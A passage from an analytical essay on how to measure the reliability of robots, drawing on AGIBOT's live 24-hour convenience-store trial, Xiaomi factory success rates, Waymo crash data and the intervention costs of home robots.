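DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. This implies up to 2,000 rejected towels, but the pass rate doesn't measure how often staff had to untangle a towel from the gripper. Loki Robotics reports that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that people had to steer them remotely in many unusual situations. Without a count of these interventions, we can't calculate the average time between them.

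Long uncut videos are better evidence of reliability than short clips because viewers can count the failures themselves. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that an edited demonstration might show the one success in 100 attempts. Figure published an hour of uncut footage of a humanoid sorting packages and claimed 95% accuracy. The robot sometimes struggled but recovered without long interruptions.

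A company can still choose which run to publish. Suppose a robot needs help every 12 hours on average. It has a 14% chance of completing a 24-hour run without help, but if the company films five runs, there is about a 52% chance that the robot will complete at least one without help. To show that it didn't pick the best of several runs, a company could announce the run in advance and broadcast it live.

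### Twenty-four hours in a Shanghai shop

From 2 to 3 November 2026, AGIBOT broadcast live as six of its wheeled G2 robots worked in a convenience store that was open to customers. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that the robots completed 1,730 tasks but that only four passed the company's assessment.

The cleaning robot came across a full bin during the night, left its route and went out of the shop. InternetUA's *У Китаї шість роботів замінили працівників магазину на добу* (2026) adds that it didn't return to its post. The other robot that failed the assessment was supposed to patrol and restock the shelves, but it was slow to spot gaps and couldn't keep up with sales. Mean time between failures wouldn't reflect this slowness, because a robot can work too slowly all day without an identifiable failure.

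The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026) gives a breakdown of the tasks:

| Task | Number completed |
|---|---|
| Greeting or serving customers | 683 |
| Fetching and delivering products | 369 |
| Restocking and inspection rounds | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Serving breakfast | 126 |

If all six robots worked the whole time, they averaged 12 tasks each per hour. About 39% of the tasks were greetings or customer service, some of which may not have required handling objects. The rest come to about seven per robot per hour. There is no count of attempts, so the totals don't give a success rate.

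These results also don't give a time between failures. Dividing the 144 robot-hours by the two robots that failed the assessment would not show that a robot fails every 72 hours, because the robots made other errors too. The cleaning robot, for example, threw away a customer's food, and another robot handed over a bottle of cola too roughly. An AGIBOT executive said the robot that fetched products had the most trouble opening cupboards.

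It is also unclear from the reports how much help the robots had. No human manager was in the shop during the night shift, but technical experts took part as mentors. According to TechSpot, the report of continuous operation doesn't specify whether individual robots stopped for charging, maintenance or human assistance. Rivière and Denain give a battery life of 10 to 20 hours for wheeled robots, so the robots probably took some breaks to charge. Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, also asks how much of the work was autonomous. Even so, the trial is more informative than most demonstrations because the public could see the failures.

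AGIBOT has proposed a unit for robot work, the Worken. To calculate it, the company multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and by a ratio that compares their output with a person's. A robot that guided visitors around a Beijing hospital worked autonomously for 170 hours in October 2026, according to 紫牛新闻's *演完“绝活”开始“算工时”* (2026), and AGIBOT converted this into 153 Worken.

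The missing 17 hours reflect the company's rating of the robot's output, not repair time, so this 90% ratio isn't a measure of availability. Very different jobs also count equally in this unit. The largest total that 胡 reports for a single deployment, 33,480 Worken, comes from 300 robots that entertain visitors at a theme park. Counting autonomous hours is still better than counting robots sold, but the figure would be much more useful alongside the number of interventions.

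### Eight hours in a car factory

Xiaomi has published success rates for humanoid robots in its car factory. Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026) reports that the success rate for placing nuts rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months, and was 90% for sorting flexible parts. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, stresses that the 98% applies to one task and that people still have to intervene. The robots worked to a 76-second cycle. If each cycle is one attempt, a robot with a 98% success rate fails about once an hour, or seven or eight times in an eight-hour shift.

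In November, two Xiaomi robots worked a full eight-hour shift. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, writes that they sorted parts with no reported malfunctions but that Xiaomi declined to say how many. With a 98% success rate and a 76-second cycle, only about one shift in 2,000 would pass without a failed attempt. At 90%, such a shift would be far rarer. Unless the robots had improved enormously since July, "no malfunctions" probably means that they didn't break down, not that every attempt succeeded. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) also questions how much of the work in Xiaomi's video was autonomous.

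Neely advises buyers to ask for a log of exceptions that records how often the robot stops, what it does then and who notices. To be useful for the calculations above, the log would also need to include the number of items attempted and the time until the robot was working again.

### Millions of miles without a driver

Driverless cars have a far longer record than robots that handle objects. Waymo compared its cars' crashes over 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's figure of an 82% reduction. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, or one every 1.5 million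 miles, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

With 185 events, the uncertainty from chance alone is only about 14% in either direction. No robot that handles objects seems to have a comparable public record of its failures. To show with 95% confidence that household robots injure someone less than once in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours without an injury. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would take about a year to reach that total.

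Waymo's figures come from the company, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has made its own comparison. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes objects that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers' crashes (*IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, 2026).

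The benefit also varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. As with the easy and hard homes, an average across these cities doesn't predict the result in a new one.

Crashes per mile also leave out other kinds of failure. Suppose a few cars in a driverless fleet start entering construction closures on freeways. Other cars running the same software may have the same fault, so the company stops all its freeway rides until it has fixed the software. If no car collides, the number of injury crashes doesn't change, but freeway rides are unavailable everywhere.

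Driving is also a different kind of task from handling objects. Rivière and Denain argue that navigation tolerates small errors, since a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. A driverless car largely has to avoid contact, whereas a household robot has to handle things all day. Waymo's record therefore shows that a machine can be dependable over long periods in a changing environment, but it is little help in predicting how soon robots will handle objects as dependably.

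### Designing the workplace around the robot

Human help and a well-arranged workspace can make a mediocre policy dependable. If a job has 20 steps that each succeed 98% of the time, and any failed step ends the job, a robot working alone finishes 67% of its jobs. If an attendant instead corrects each failed step and the robot carries on, every job gets finished, with an average of 0.4 interventions per job. At half a minute per intervention, the attendant spends an average of 12 seconds on each job. If engineers then add a tray that presents every part at the same angle, and this raises the success rate per step to 99.5%, the average falls to 0.1 interventions per job without any change to the policy.

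The tray helps because it keeps each step's starting state within the range where the skill works. It also stops small errors from carrying over, since the next part arrives in the same position even if the robot handled the last one badly. In a factory, someone would also have fixed the height of the shelf that held the bacon in the BEHAVIOR trials.

Short, separate tasks limit the damage from failures that remain. When a robot folds a napkin badly, the next napkin is unaffected, so a day of folding involves thousands of movements but no long plan. Many warehouse jobs have the same structure. A robot can also push a difficult item into a separate lane and continue working. A person can deal with all such items together later, which takes only a little labour. Changes to the workspace can even make an otherwise irreversible failure recoverable, as the shelf below the table's edge did in the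 experiments by Shaik and Venkataraman.

Amazon's Vulcan, which picks items from storage pods and stows them, shows several of these choices. It is a fixed arm with a limited range of movement, it works in an area without people, and it calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads containers by itself after an employee brings it to the right place. In both cases, people removed the hardest parts of the robot's job.

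Older factory robots take this approach much further. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) indicates how many there are, and Rivière and Denain note that the large majority of industrial robots follow scripted or remotely controlled routines. An arm that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames can be very reliable with almost no ability to adapt, because the factory delivers each frame to the same position. Neely concludes that repetitive work in a controlled setting is "largely solved". That is fair for scripted machines, but Xiaomi's 90% success rate at sorting flexible parts suggests that it overstates the reliability of robots with learned policies.

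### What homes can and can't borrow

Most of these measures are hard to apply in a home. Rivière and Denain point out that a factory can keep its environment stable while a home changes constantly, and that people don't want to retrain a robot every time they buy new pans. A home also usually has no attendant, and a household robot is most useful when its owner is out, which is also when a failure takes longest to repair.

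Suppose a home robot needs help every 2.8 hours and works two hours a day. It will need help about five times a week, which many owners would find tiresome. A company could employ remote operators instead. If every problem took two minutes to solve remotely, one operator could in theory keep 83 robots working. But if one problem in 20 required an hour-long visit, the average time per intervention would rise from two minutes to almost five, and the limit would fall to 34 robots. Rare failures that require a visit can therefore account for most of the cost.

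Speed matters less at home, so a robot can work slowly and check each step. Rivière and Denain estimate that a household robot could be five times slower than a person without losing its value if it works while the owner is away. Owners can also make some tasks easier, for example by keeping the cups in a fixed place on an open shelf so that the robot doesn't have to open a cupboard door.

The choice of chores may matter most. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% at harder items such as jeans. A laundry robot could fold the T-shirts, leave the jeans in a pile, and still save its owner work. Cooking leaves much less room for skipping the hard parts, because the steps depend on one another and, as Rivière and Denain note, timing constraints make errors unrecoverable. A robot can't leave a pan on a hot stove for hours while it waits for help, as it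 could with a half-folded shirt.
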